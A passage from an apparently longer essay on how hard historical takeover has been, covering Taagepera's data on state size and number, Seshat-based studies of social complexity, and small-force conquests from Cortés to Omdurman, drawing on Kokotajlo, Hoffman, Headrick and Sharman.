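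Holding territory doesn't seem to have become easier over time. Taagepera measures how long each polity stayed above half of its maximum stable size. The median for the 78 major polities that have run their full course is 130 years, with no upward or downward trend over five millennia. Only 16 polities lasted 300 years or more. By his figures, the Mongol Empire stayed above half of its peak for roughly 85 years. Polities that expanded slowly tended to last somewhat longer. His average curve implies that a polity that took four times as long to expand would last about twice as long, but the correlation is weak. The median could miss a recent improvement because it leaves out states that still exist, including China and Russia, which have both lasted more than two centuries by his measure.

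### The effective number of states

The area of the largest state is only part of the picture. An empire that holds a quarter of the world and faces thousands of villages is in a very different position from one that faces three equal rivals. To capture this, Taagepera calculates an "effective number" of polities. If s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are the shares of the world's land that each polity holds, then

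N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …).

If four states each hold a quarter of the land, N = 1 / (4 × 0.0625) = 4. If one state holds 70% and three others hold 10% each, the squared shares sum to 0.52 and N is about 1.9. Small polities hardly affect the result, which is useful because atlases often have little information about them.

N can be misleading about takeover, though, because it can be the same whether or not one state holds a majority of the land. In one of Taagepera's examples, four states hold 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land, and N is 3. In another, N is also 3, but the largest of seven states holds 53% and the next largest 17%.

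By area, N fell from perhaps a million before the first states to 24 in 1995. The starting figure is a very rough estimate based on groups of about ten people each controlling about 100 km², and Taagepera allows that the true value could be ten times lower. The fall is close to exponential, with N halving about every 365 years. By population, N starts at about a thousand and halves only about every 870 years, and an exponential curve fits less well.

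If both trends continued, N would reach 1 around the year 3800 by area and 4300 by population. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok 2024) revises these dates to 3700 and 5000, and gets 4600 from a combination of several measures. The population date moved by 700 years between two versions of the same calculation, so it is a weak forecast, and Taagepera never claims that it is one.

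Robert Carneiro, whose theory of trapped farmers came up earlier, counted polities without weighting them by size. In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, a 2005 lecture, he estimated that the number of independent political units peaked at around half a million in about 1500 BC, most of them single villages, and had since fallen to 193. He called the trend almost irresistible and thought it pointed to the political unification of the world. In 1978, according to Taagepera, he had projected a single state by about 2300. In 2005 he said it would take hundreds of years, maybe thousands. The longer estimate fits his own numbers better, since a steady percentage decline from half a million in 1500 BC to 193 in 2005 would not reach one until about 4350.

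Another forecaster of the 1960s, Raoul Naroll, gave even odds of a world state by 2200. He assumed there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991.

All these extrapolations assume that the fall from 24 to 1 would continue the process that took the world from a million to 24. This assumption is weak, which matters a great deal for the argument about late stages. Nearly all of the past decline came from states absorbing villages and smaller states, and none of the data comes from a world in which one power was close to holding everything. If resistance grows steeply as a conqueror's share approaches 100%, the curve would flatten in a range that nobody has observed.

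Taagepera points out that states often set past size records by taking in land where hardly anyone lived, such as the steppe, the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. States have now divided up all such land outside Antarctica. Any future record, he writes, will have to come from adding other states' territory, by conquest or by voluntary union.

### Land and people tell different stories

The history of takeover looks quite different when states are measured by population instead of area. The largest state's share of the world's land rose, with setbacks, to a peak under Britain in the 1920s. Taagepera finds that concentration by population rose until about AD 100 and then stayed roughly level for nearly two thousand years. The effective number of states by population reached its lowest value, about 5, around AD 100 and again after 1800.

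The table gives examples, with areas from Taagepera. Each land share is the area divided by the 133 million km² of dry land outside Antarctica.

| State | Area (million km²) | Share of land | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achaemenid Persia, about 480 BC | 5.5 | 4% | 44%, disputed |
| Tang China, about 800 | 3 to 4 | 2–3% | 23% |
| Islamic Caliphate, about 800 | 8.3 | 6% | 15% |
| Qing China, about 1800 | 14.7 | 11% | 37% |
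| British Empire, about 1910 | 31.8 | 24% | about 23% |

The Persian figure is the most famous and probably the least reliable. It comes from Guinness World Records, which credits the empire with 49.4 million of the world's 112.4 million people in 480 BC. There was no world census at the time, and modern estimates range from about 100 million to more than 150 million people for the world and from about 17 million to 35 million for the empire. The empire's share could therefore be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

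The effective number, N, gives a rough check on the 44% figure. If one state had 44% of the world's people, its share squared would be 0.19, so N could not be higher than 5.2 even if everyone else lived in tiny villages. The world of 480 BC would then have been about as concentrated as at any other time in history, which is hard to reconcile with Taagepera's estimate that concentration kept rising for another six centuries. Other large populations in China and India would lower N further.

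The Qing figure is also an estimate, but a firmer one. It is the share of the world's people who lived on the territory of today's People's Republic of China, nearly all of which the Qing ruled. The same territory had about 35% of the world's people in AD 200, when the Han dynasty was close to collapse. Even without the Persian record, then, the British Empire did not rule the largest share of humanity, because the Qing had ruled a larger one a century earlier, though the British ruled more land than any state before them.

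This weakens the claim that takeover kept getting easier through the 1800s. The claim holds for area and for the ability to send troops to distant coasts, but not for the share of the world's people under one ruler, which had already reached about a third in ancient China.

Because Taagepera measures states as a share of the whole globe, his figures also understate how thoroughly some rulers dominated the world they could reach. He treats all of humanity as one system because innovations eventually spread nearly everywhere, although light cavalry took 400 years to get from the Middle East to China. The sociologist Chase-Dunn and his colleagues instead compare small regional systems with continental and global ones. Their approach is closer to the definition of takeover used here.

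Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) estimates the share of each region's population that lived under its largest state. At its height, Rome ruled about four-fifths of all Europeans, and no state since has come close to that share in Europe. In East Asia, a single empire repeatedly ruled most of the population. The contrast between Europe and China after Rome's fall is too large to be a result of how the regions are defined, although Europe is a slightly strange unit for Rome because many of the empire's subjects lived in Africa and Asia.

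China and Europe had many of the same weapons and animals for most of this period, yet China kept reuniting while Europe never did. This is hard to explain with any theory in which the technology level alone sets the difficulty of takeover. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) tested whether geography could explain the difference, using a model built from the terrain and the location of productive farmland. Either factor alone was enough to produce a united China and a divided Europe in the model, so the result doesn't show which one was responsible.

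### Was there a ceiling of 60 million?

The forum estimate that the largest states of the first millennium AD had about 60 million people, to within a factor of two, looks about right. The Han census of AD 2 counted nearly 58 million people, and historians often put Rome at 60 million or somewhat more. Taagepera gives the Tang about 50 million in 800, and the Caliphate about 34 million.

After that, China exceeded the supposed limit. Historians usually put the Song dynasty at around 100 million people by 1100, and the Ming at 150 million or more by 1600. The Qing's 37% share of the world's population in 1800 means about 330 million people, more than five times the limit, in an empire with no railways, steamships or telegraph.

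A ceiling on the share of humanity would fit the Chinese record better than a ceiling on the number of people. China's share was 35% in the year 200 and 37% in 1800, while its population grew about fivefold. Most of that growth came from births inside territory China already held, and the Song had far more subjects than the Han on about half as much land. So although the pattern matches what the participant who compared conquest to an epidemic expected, that empires would grow with the population of their world, headcounts are a poor test of either side's theory, because an empire can grow fivefold without getting any better at conquest. They do show that premodern governments could administer hundreds of millions of people, so an inability to rule more people was not what stopped conquerors at 60 million.

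### More states since 1945

After a long decline, the number of states has risen since 1945. The United Nations had 51 founding members that year and has 193 members today. This comparison overstates the increase, because some states that existed in 1945, such as Switzerland, Germany and Japan, were not founding members. Most of the remaining growth came from colonies that gained independence, and later from the breakup of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia.

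The change is smaller when states are weighted by size. Taagepera's effective number of states by area rose from 9 in 1925 to 19 in 1990 and 24 in 1995. His fitted curve gives about 33 for 1925 and 29 for 1995. The European empires had thus made territory far more concentrated than the long-run trend implied, and decolonisation mostly brought the world back to that trend. Taagepera sees limited room for further fragmentation, since the effective number would still be under 30 even if Russia lost its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet regained independence, and Kashmir and the Sikh region left India.

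The reversal is larger when measured by population. The effective number rose from around 5 in the 1800s to 15 in 1995, while the trend would put it at about 6. It rose partly because populations outside China grew faster than China's, which has nothing to do with conquest.

These figures partly support the second half of the proposed curve, because the largest share of land under one state has fallen by half since 1920, from about 27% to Russia's 13%. But they don't show that conquest became harder, because they can't distinguish states that stopped trying to conquer from states that tried and failed.

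### Did war make states large?

The atlas data show when states grew but not why. The jump around 600 BC came at about the time cavalry and iron weapons were spreading across Eurasia, and several researchers have tried to find out whether this was a coincidence.

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) simulates three thousand years of war in Africa and Eurasia on a map divided into squares of 100 by 100 km. Every square with farming starts as its own polity and can attack its neighbours. The squares also gain and lose "ultrasocial" traits, which are norms and institutions that help very large groups cooperate, such as professional bureaucracies or trust between ethnic groups. Maintaining these traits takes resources, so a community on its own tends to lose them.

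A polity's power in war is

P = 1 + β × U × S,

where U is its average number of ultrasocial traits, S is its size and β is a constant. Defenders get a bonus for mountains. If the attacker is stronger, the chance that it wins is the difference between the two powers divided by their sum. An attacker with three times the defender's power wins half the time, and one with nine times the power wins 80% of the time. Because size adds to power, each conquest makes the next one easier. Large polities can also fall apart, and are more likely to do so if they have few ultrasocial traits.

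In the model, military technology starts in the squares next to the Eurasian steppe, where nomads developed chariots and mounted archery, and spreads outwards. It raises the chance that the losers adopt the winners' institutions or disappear, on the reasoning that better offensive weapons make victories more decisive. It doesn't affect who wins. Ultrasocial traits spread because the polities that have them win more wars and impose them on others.

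The researchers compared the model's results with maps of all states larger than about 100,000 km² between 1500 BC and AD 1500. They measured how often each of 2,647 squares lay inside a large state in each of the three millennia, which gave them 7,941 data points. The model explained 65% of the variation. This fell to 16% without the effect of military technology, to 17% when the technology started in random places instead of near the steppe, and to 48% without the effect of mountains.

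Explaining 65% of the variation is impressive for such a simple model, but that figure depends on choosing good values for its twelve parameters. With a broad range of other values, the model explained about half of the variation. The comparison also can't separate the effects of military technology from those of other things that spread from the steppe or depended on being close to it. For example, fear of nomad raids might have pushed farming societies to unite even if their weapons had stayed the same.

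In the model, war makes large states possible by spreading institutions that hold them together. The formula for winning doesn't include weapons, so the model isn't evidence that iron or cavalry gave attackers an advantage over defenders. The model also has no alliances, yet it reproduces much of the real map of empires with disintegration as the main limit on their growth. The map alone therefore isn't good evidence that coalitions stopped empires from growing.

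The causation could also run the other way, with large states making better weapons. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in *Rise of the war machines*, using Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence about past societies, coded by researchers and assistants. The sample covers 35 areas around the world, each roughly 100 by 100 km, and includes the polity that held each area at every century mark, for a total of 373 societies. The researchers gave each society a score based on which of 46 military technologies it had, then estimated how well conditions in one century predicted the score in the next.

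World population, closeness to the Silk Routes, and the spread of iron and cavalry all predicted better military technology. Farm productivity had a weaker effect, which some checks didn't support. Neither the size of a polity nor the sophistication of its government had a detectable effect. A simpler analysis that left out each area's past score and its cultural links with other areas still explained 72% of the variation.

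If this is right, conquest does not by itself give a conqueror better weapons than his neighbours, though he may still gain from economies of scale in using the weapons everyone has. Turchin and colleagues also found that late adopters tended to catch up with the leading regions and end up with similar sets of weapons, as we would expect from Christiano's argument about diffusion. But a record with one entry per century can't show a thirty-year lead, and thirty years was often long enough to conquer a neighbour.

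### Seventeen explanations and one databank

In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) used the same 373 societies to compare rival explanations of why societies became large and complex. The three outcomes were social scale (a combination of population, territory and the size of the largest settlement), the number of levels in the hierarchy, and how specialised the government was. The 17 possible causes included irrigation, markets, class divisions, human sacrifice and belief in punishing gods. They fitted more than 100,000 combinations of these variables and chose among them with a criterion that penalises extra variables.

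The evidence was strongest for the joint spread of iron and cavalry. The general score for military technology, the productivity of farming, and the time since a region had adopted farming each had an additional effect on all three outcomes. The other proposed causes had weak or inconsistent effects.

The iron-and-cavalry variable describes something that happened largely once, in Eurasia, mostly in the first millennium BC, so anything else that spread along the same routes at the same time could produce a similar correlation. The military score is also open to interpretation. Turchin and colleagues use it as a proxy for the intensity of warfare, because people buy expensive armour and build walls when their neighbours threaten them. On that reading, states grew because they were in danger, which could be true whether weapons made conquest easier, made it harder or did neither.

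Seshat has drawn criticism, most seriously over missing data. In 2019 a team that included Turchin and Whitehouse published a paper in *Nature* that used the databank to argue that belief in moralising gods came after the rise of complex societies. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that this conclusion depended on treating the belief as absent in many cases where the data were missing. The team retracted the paper in 2021. The later studies instead fill in missing data on possible causes many times with plausible values and check whether the results hold. This is standard practice, but it can't recover evidence that has been lost.

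The 35 areas are also not fully independent, because a large empire may cover several of them at once. Few studies offer an independent check on the results. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical approaches to history, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which drew on Seshat. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* describes the causes of such complexity as contentious and cites work that stresses population growth and the need to process information, as well as work that stresses environmental risk.

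### Grain and taxes

One of the explanations that did badly in the 2022 test concerns whether conquest is profitable. Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argued in *The Origin of the State* (2022) that the rise of states depended on how easily someone could take a farmer's crop. Farmers harvest grain in a short season and have to store it, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry off something that keeps. Cassava is much harder to tax because it can stay in the ground for months and rots soon after someone digs it up.

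They tested this with data on several hundred traditional societies and estimates of the calories that cereals and root crops could yield in each region. Societies tended to have more levels of hierarchy where cereals had a larger advantage over roots. The land's general productivity had no clear effect after they accounted for this. They sensibly used the crops' potential yields rather than what societies actually grew, because a state might force its subjects to grow grain, which would make the crop a result of hierarchy instead of a cause.

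Turchin and colleagues found support for productivity but no consistent support for grain, so their results conflict with those of Mayshar, Moav and Pascali on both points. However, the two studies measure slightly different things. The Seshat test follows large societies over centuries and records only whether each society's main crop was a cereal or a root. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali compare many small societies, mostly as ethnographers found them in recent times. Grain could easily matter when a village becomes a chiefdom and matter much less when a kingdom becomes an empire, since nearly all the contenders at that later stage eat grain.

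An example from Carneiro's lecture fits the grain theory, though he may not have intended it to. He lived among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, whose manioc (cassava) farming produced more per unit of land and labour than Inca farming did. Yet the Kuikuru lived in an independent village of about 145 people, while the Inca ruled some ten million. Carneiro attributed the difference to circumscription, but another reason might be that nobody could have taxed the manioc. The Inca grew potatoes as well as maize, but they freeze-dried the potatoes and kept them in storehouses, so this root crop was taxable too.

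In terms of the earlier model of surplus, a ruler's income depends on how much surplus there is and how much of it he can find and carry away. Farming would then have made conquest profitable much sooner in some places than in others with similar technology.

### Replacement without an empire

Every measure so far is based on states, and there were hardly any before about 3000 BC. Ancient DNA suggests that some groups nevertheless came to dominate very large areas. Farmers of Anatolian descent spread across Europe from roughly 6500 to 4000 BC. In much of the continent, their descendants largely replaced the local foragers, though the two groups also mixed.

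Another large change began around 3000 BC, when herders moved west from the steppe north of the Black Sea. Haak and colleagues (2015) estimated that people of the Corded Ware culture in Germany got about three-quarters of their ancestry from these herders. Olalde and colleagues (2018) found that newcomers from the continent with steppe ancestry replaced about 90% of Britain's gene pool within a few hundred years of 2450 BC. Most conquerors with ships and rifles replaced a smaller share of the local population.

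These cases look like counterexamples to the idea that takeover was hardest in the Stone Age. A Stone Age population could gradually fill a continent, even though no single band could govern one. The farmers' technology was far ahead of the foragers', though both were at a very low level, which fits the view that the gap matters more than the level. Britain fits this view less well, because the people there already farmed and the newcomers' main visible advantage was metalworking.

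We can't tell from DNA how much of this was conquest. Disease may have killed many people before the newcomers arrived, and researchers have found traces of plague in skeletons from the period. If slightly more of one group's children survive, that group can also replace most of a population over twenty generations with little fighting. But in Iberia, the incoming male lines replaced almost all of the local ones by about 2000 BC, while only about 40% of overall ancestry changed. Such an imbalance is hard to explain unless some men had much more power than others.

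None of this was a takeover under the definition used here, because there was no single actor. The farmers' expansion took about 2,500 years and involved thousands of villages that had no common ruler and sometimes massacred one another. Nobody could have decided to stop or redirect it. The distinction would have meant very little to the foragers, who lost their land either way, but it matters for comparisons with later periods. Prehistoric Europe contains nothing close to a takeover if that requires one ruler who can give orders across a continent. If it only requires that one group's descendants end up with the land, the nearest equivalent among the later empires is the European settlement of the Americas and Australia, which also outlasted the empires that began it.

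## Conquests by small forces between 1500 and 1900

Between 1519 and 1533, expeditions of a few hundred Spaniards overthrew the two largest states in the Americas. By 1914 Europeans had taken control of 84% of the world's land, by the economic historian Philip Hoffman's count. Control was divided among rival states, so no single actor took over the world. Even the British Empire held only about a quarter of the world's land and people. But small forces conquered large populations many times in these four centuries, and people who think a modest technological lead could be enough for a takeover usually start with these cases.

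### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, according to AI Impacts. He marched towards Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, an island city of more than 200,000 people. On the way he fought some of the local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, let him into the city, and Cortés took him hostage and governed through him. In 1520 a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him, because his expedition was illegal. Cortés surprised the force, defeated it and recruited the survivors. That summer the city's people rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out at night with heavy losses.

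They took refuge in Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. In May 1521 Cortés attacked the capital again with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. The city fell in August.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just beaten his brother in a civil war and agreed to a meeting because Pizarro said he came in peace. Pizarro's men ambushed Atahualpa's retinue and captured him. Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner for months, then killed him and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, later rebelled. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco. The conquerors then fought a civil war among themselves, and Spain didn't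 finish the conquest until 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque wanted trade more than land. In 1506 he helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ports that controlled commerce in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, but some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. In 1510 he captured Goa with the help of Timoji, a local corsair, lost it, and recaptured it. He took Malacca, near modern Singapore, in 1511. His attack on Aden, which he needed to close the Red Sea, failed in 1513, and he didn't secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. AI Impacts says he had completed the plan by 1513, which is too early.

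### Was a small lead enough?

Kokotajlo uses these cases to argue that a group need not become stronger than everyone else combined before it takes over the world. The Spaniards had steel, horses and gunpowder, which the Aztecs and Incas lacked. But by his account their guns took two minutes to reload, they mostly fought with swords, and many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Their enemies killed many of them and nearly wiped them out several times. Albuquerque's lead was smaller still and lay mainly in his ships, armour and cannon.

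Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors could have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it, and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better. He thinks they would have lacked the invaders' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. Atahualpa apparently knew nothing of what had happened to Moctezuma thirteen years earlier. The forum argument that early victims had no way to warn the next people in line fits this case well, though it fails for the Greeks and Persians.

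One could reasonably object that this lead was not modest. The Aztecs and Incas had no iron weapons and had never faced cavalry, and small groups of horsemen repeatedly scattered much larger bodies of infantry. The lead was small compared with that of a modern army over a medieval one, but much larger than any lead one European state had over another.

In Kokotajlo's model, a conqueror wins by getting people to obey him, and people tend to obey whoever they expect others to obey. Game theorists call an option that people settle on for this reason a Schelling point. After each victory, even people the conqueror has not yet fought have more reason to expect that others will obey him. Cortés's army grew from about 500 to at least 81,000 in two years.

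By the final siege, the two sides were similar in size. Kokotajlo says 98% of Cortés's army was native, and the figures for the siege imply about 99%. The historian Matthew Restall stresses these indigenous armies in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, a participant cited Restall as saying that the peoples of Mexico were looking for allies against one another, especially against the strongest local power.

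If this is right, the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés to balance against the Aztecs, not to side with the strongest power. He was useful to them partly because he looked too weak to replace their enemy. The argument about late stages would then explain both why the Aztecs fell and why later conquerors might stall. It also suggests that a newcomer can exploit a coalition against the current leader, as long as its members underestimate him.

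Evidence from Mexico suggests that conquering one region can make the next one easier. Another participant concluded that it shouldn't, because local support helps only at the start, but Cortés sent native armies against neighbouring states immediately after the siege, and the Tlaxcalans kept a favoured status under Spanish rule. The Spaniards also left most local rulers in place and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour, so many people who had paid the Aztecs now paid Spain. Direct control took far longer than conquest. According to the participant who cited Restall, the last native rebellion against European control in Mexico ended in 1933.

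Smallpox may have mattered more than any of this. Readers of the AI Impacts post, including Matthew Barnett, argued that Old World diseases had destroyed these societies and the Spaniards had merely moved in. Kokotajlo added a caveat that small forces can win "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three history books.

Kokotajlo and Barnett disagreed mostly about how a society's strength depends on its population. If a state is 10,000 times the size of the invading force and an epidemic kills nine-tenths of its people, it is still 1,000 times the size, so Kokotajlo thought the result remained surprising. Barnett thought such a state hardly exists, because the survivors are ill or hungry, their commanders are dead, and nobody knows whom to obey.

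The timing in Mexico supports Kokotajlo's argument, because Cortés had captured the emperor and won over Tlaxcala before smallpox arrived in 1520. Peru fits his argument less well, since an epidemic probably killed the previous emperor and so set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans without bands of adventurers taking over their kingdoms, which suggests that disease alone isn't enough. But Europe faced no outsiders who had both better weapons and immunity to the plague. Disease probably mattered most for holding conquered territory. The population of central Mexico fell by roughly 80 to 90% in the century after the conquest, which left far fewer people to rebel.

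Albuquerque's case avoids this problem, because his opponents already lived with the same diseases. His success is good evidence that a small force could beat a larger one. It is weak evidence that such a force could have conquered India, because taking a port is a much smaller achievement than taking an empire. A fleet could concentrate on one harbour, and a garrison there could get food and reinforcements by sea. The large inland states drew most of their income from farmland that no ship could reach, and they could often tolerate a foreign fort on the coast. This may be why Portugal held Goa until 1961, longer than Spain held Mexico.

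### Soldiers and credit in India

England's East India Company, a trading company with its own army, went to war with the Mughal Empire in the 1680s and lost. It had to apologise to the emperor Aurangzeb and pay a fine to get its trading rights back. Seventy years later it conquered Bengal. Its weapons had improved by then, but so had Indian ones. The bigger change was that the Mughal Empire had broken into competing states.

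At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 soldiers, roughly two-thirds of them Indian, against about 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. Much of the opposing army did not fight because its commander, Mir Jafar, had agreed to change sides in return for the throne. A family of Indian bankers had also joined the plot. Fewer than 30 of Clive's men were killed.

In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. These taxes, along with loans from Indian bankers, paid for Indian soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By the 1790s the Company had more revenue than any other power in India, and by the early 1800s it had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. This fits Kokotajlo's model well, except that the Company's followers joined for regular pay as much as for a share in victory.

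The Company's lead in weapons was fairly small throughout. Its Indian rivals cast good cannon and hired European officers, and the southern state of Mysore used iron-cased rockets that the British later copied. When the future Duke of Wellington beat a Maratha army at Assaye in 1803, his own army suffered more than 1,500 casualties in one afternoon. The Company's main advantages were credit, a navy that no Indian state could match, and an organisation that kept working when its leader died.

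Relying on local soldiers also made the conquest vulnerable. In 1857 most of the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and Britain came close to losing northern India. It recovered with troops from home and with other Indian soldiers, many of them from the Punjab, which Britain had recently conquered.

### Steam, quinine and rifles in Africa

As late as the 1870s, Europeans ruled only about a tenth of Africa, mostly near the coasts, but by 1914 they ruled about nine-tenths. In *Power over Peoples*, Headrick traces six centuries of Western conquest and asks why better technology brought victory in some places and not in others. For the 1800s he singles out steam power, medicine and weapons, which he considers "necessary but not sufficient", according to a review in *Connections*.

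Disease had protected tropical Africa from Europeans, whereas in the Americas it had helped them. In the 1820s and 1830s the British garrison in Sierra Leone lost nearly half its men every year, mostly to fevers. A steamer expedition up the Niger in 1841 lost about a third of its Europeans. In 1854 the crew of another steamer took quinine every day during about four months on the river, and nobody died. Steamers could travel against wind and current, so a gunboat could carry artillery hundreds of kilometres inland.

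The gap in firearms widened later. A soldier with a musket had to stand to push powder and ball down the barrel, and managed two or three shots a minute. A breech-loading rifle, which loads from the rear, let him lie behind cover and fire several times faster. The Maxim machine gun of 1884 fired about 500 rounds a minute. In 1890 European states tried to keep the gap from closing by agreeing to restrict the sale of modern guns across most of tropical Africa.

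The battles of Adwa and Omdurman, fought thirty months apart, had opposite results. At Adwa, an Italian army invading northern Ethiopia fought the army of Emperor Menelik II. At Omdurman, an Anglo-Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener fought the army of the Mahdist state, which ruled Sudan. The figures are approximate, especially for the African armies.

| | Adwa, 1 March 1896 | Omdurman, 2 September 1898 |
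|---|---|---|
| European-led army | 17,700, including thousands of Eritreans | 25,800, two-thirds Egyptian and Sudanese |
| Opposing army | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Killed on the European-led side | 6,000 or more | fewer than 50 |
| Killed on the opposing side | 4,000 to 5,000 | 11,000 |

At Omdurman, the losing side had more than 200 men killed for each man the winners lost. At Adwa, about a third of the Italian army was killed and several thousand more men were captured.

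The most obvious difference is weapons. Most of Menelik's soldiers had rifles, and he had about 40 pieces of artillery. He had bought arms from several European countries and received some from Italy itself, which had hoped to make him a client. The Mahdists had some rifles too, but most carried spears and swords.

Tactics, supplies and alliances also mattered at Omdurman and Adwa. At Omdurman, the Mahdists charged in daylight across open ground at Kitchener's army, which was waiting for them with artillery, Maxim guns and gunboats on the Nile. Kitchener had spent more than two years advancing up the river and had built a railway across the desert to supply his troops. At Adwa, the Italians marched at night through mountains with bad maps, and their brigades lost touch with one another, so the Ethiopians could attack them one at a time. The Italians might have done much better if they had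 waited in a strong position, since Menelik's army was running out of food. Menelik had also persuaded most of Ethiopia's rival lords to fight beside him, so Italy couldn't find allies like those Cortés had found in Tlaxcala.

Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence after Adwa but kept its colony in Eritrea. When it invaded again in 1935, with aircraft, poison gas and a far larger army, it took the Ethiopian capital in seven months and held the country for five years. Ethiopia had closed much of the gap in weapons by buying rifles, but it still lacked the industry to keep up as weapons improved.

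### Hoffman's tournament

In the article *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* and the book *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), Hoffman tries to explain why the gap opened. Gunpowder weapons came from China, and armies all over Eurasia used them, yet by the 1700s Europeans led in making and using them. Historians often credit competition between European states. Hoffman replies that other regions had competition too, so historians still need to explain what kind of competition leads to better weapons.

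In his model, two rulers decide whether to fight over a prize worth P, which may be land, trade or glory. Going to war costs each of them a fixed amount b for setting up an army or navy. Ruler 1 then puts in resources z₁, and ruler 2 puts in z₂. Each unit costs ruler 1 an amount c₁ and ruler 2 an amount c₂, which reflects how much trouble a ruler has in raising taxes and men. The chance of winning equals a ruler's share of the total resources, so ruler 1 can expect to gain

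P × z₁ / (z₁ + z₂) − c₁ × z₁ − b.

If both choose their best level of spending, the total they put in is P / (c₁ + c₂). Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each ruler's cost per unit is 1. Each puts in 25 units, wins half the time, and expects to gain 25 before paying the fixed cost. If ruler 2's cost per unit is 4, he puts in 4 units against his rival's 16, wins one time in five, and expects to gain 4 before the fixed cost. With a fixed cost of 10, the evenly matched rulers fight, but the weaker ruler in the second case stays out.

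In the model, people learn by fighting, so nobody learns anything when the weaker ruler decides not to fight. Each unit of resources spent on war gives another chance of finding an improvement. If that chance is 1%, the 50 units that the evenly matched rulers spend give about a 40% chance of at least one improvement in each war. If taxation were twice as difficult for both of them, they would spend 25 units and the chance would fall to about 22%.

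The theory therefore requires frequent wars between similar states, heavy spending, the use of gunpowder rather than older weapons, and few obstacles to adopting an enemy's improvements. According to Insight Turkey's review of the book, only Western Europe met all four conditions continuously from 1400. China was so large that it had no equal nearby, and early guns were of limited use against its most dangerous enemies, mounted nomads. India had many gunpowder wars in the 1700s, but its rulers found it harder to raise money for them, which fits the Company's advantage in credit.

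The model explains why one region might pull ahead, but a gap also requires the rest of the world to copy slowly. If improvements had spread as fast as Europeans made them, the tournament would have raised the level of technology everywhere. The model also does little to explain how a few hundred men conquered an empire. In the Caltech interview *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, Hoffman says that gunpowder "allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence". That describes a fort or an armed ship better than it describes Pizarro's force, which did most of its killing with swords.

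### Advantages that wear off

Headrick agrees that Europeans often had better technology, but argues that it helped them only in particular environments, and only until their opponents found a way to counter it. Sailing ships gave Portugal an advantage in the Indian Ocean for a century but couldn't beat Muslim galleys in the Red Sea. The weapons and methods that the Spanish used to conquer Mexico and Peru failed in Chile and in Africa.

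A centralised empire was easier for a small force to conquer than scattered villages, because a conqueror who captured its ruler could take over its government. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor to capture and no tax system to take over. They acquired Spanish horses, learned to fight on them, and killed two Spanish governors in the 1500s. Spain eventually abandoned its towns south of the Biobío River. The Mapuche kept their independence until the 1880s, when Chile conquered them with modern rifles.

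Connections praises Headrick's chapters on industrial technology but finds those on earlier periods weaker. It says he is out of touch with recent research on India and most of the Americas, and underestimates how much indigenous people did to sustain the European empires there. These faults don't much affect his main argument. If anything, a larger role for indigenous people means that technology explains less.

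His argument is also compatible with lasting gains from better technology. A temporary advantage is enough if the conqueror can finish and set up a government before his opponents catch up. Thirty years can be long enough, since Europeans divided up most of Africa in about that time.

### Empires of the weak

Jason Sharman, a political scientist at Cambridge, argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans had little military lead before industrialisation. He rejects the conventional view that military competition gave them a decisive advantage in technology, tactics and institutions. The wars that supposedly created this advantage involved large standing armies of drilled infantry, which Europeans almost never used overseas. Times Higher Education's review of the book adds that many colonies began as private ventures of joint-stock companies, and that trading rights in Asia and Africa largely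 depended on the goodwill of powerful local states.

His article *Myths of military revolution* attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to Europeans' ability to win local allies, and especially to their deference to states too strong to fight. The Company, for example, apologized to Aurangzeb. Europeans also lost strongholds to local powers. The Chinese commander Koxinga expelled the Dutch from Taiwan in 1662, and the Omanis took the Portuguese fort at Mombasa in 1698.

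The Manchu conquest of China, the largest conquest of the 1600s, also supports Sharman. The Manchus, who probably numbered a million at most, entered Beijing in 1644, conquered a country of more than 100 million, and ruled it as the Qing dynasty until 1912. They had no general lead in weapons and relied on Chinese soldiers and gunners who had changed sides. They gathered allies as they advanced, much as in Kokotajlo's model, but without the technological edge that he thinks the conquistadors needed.

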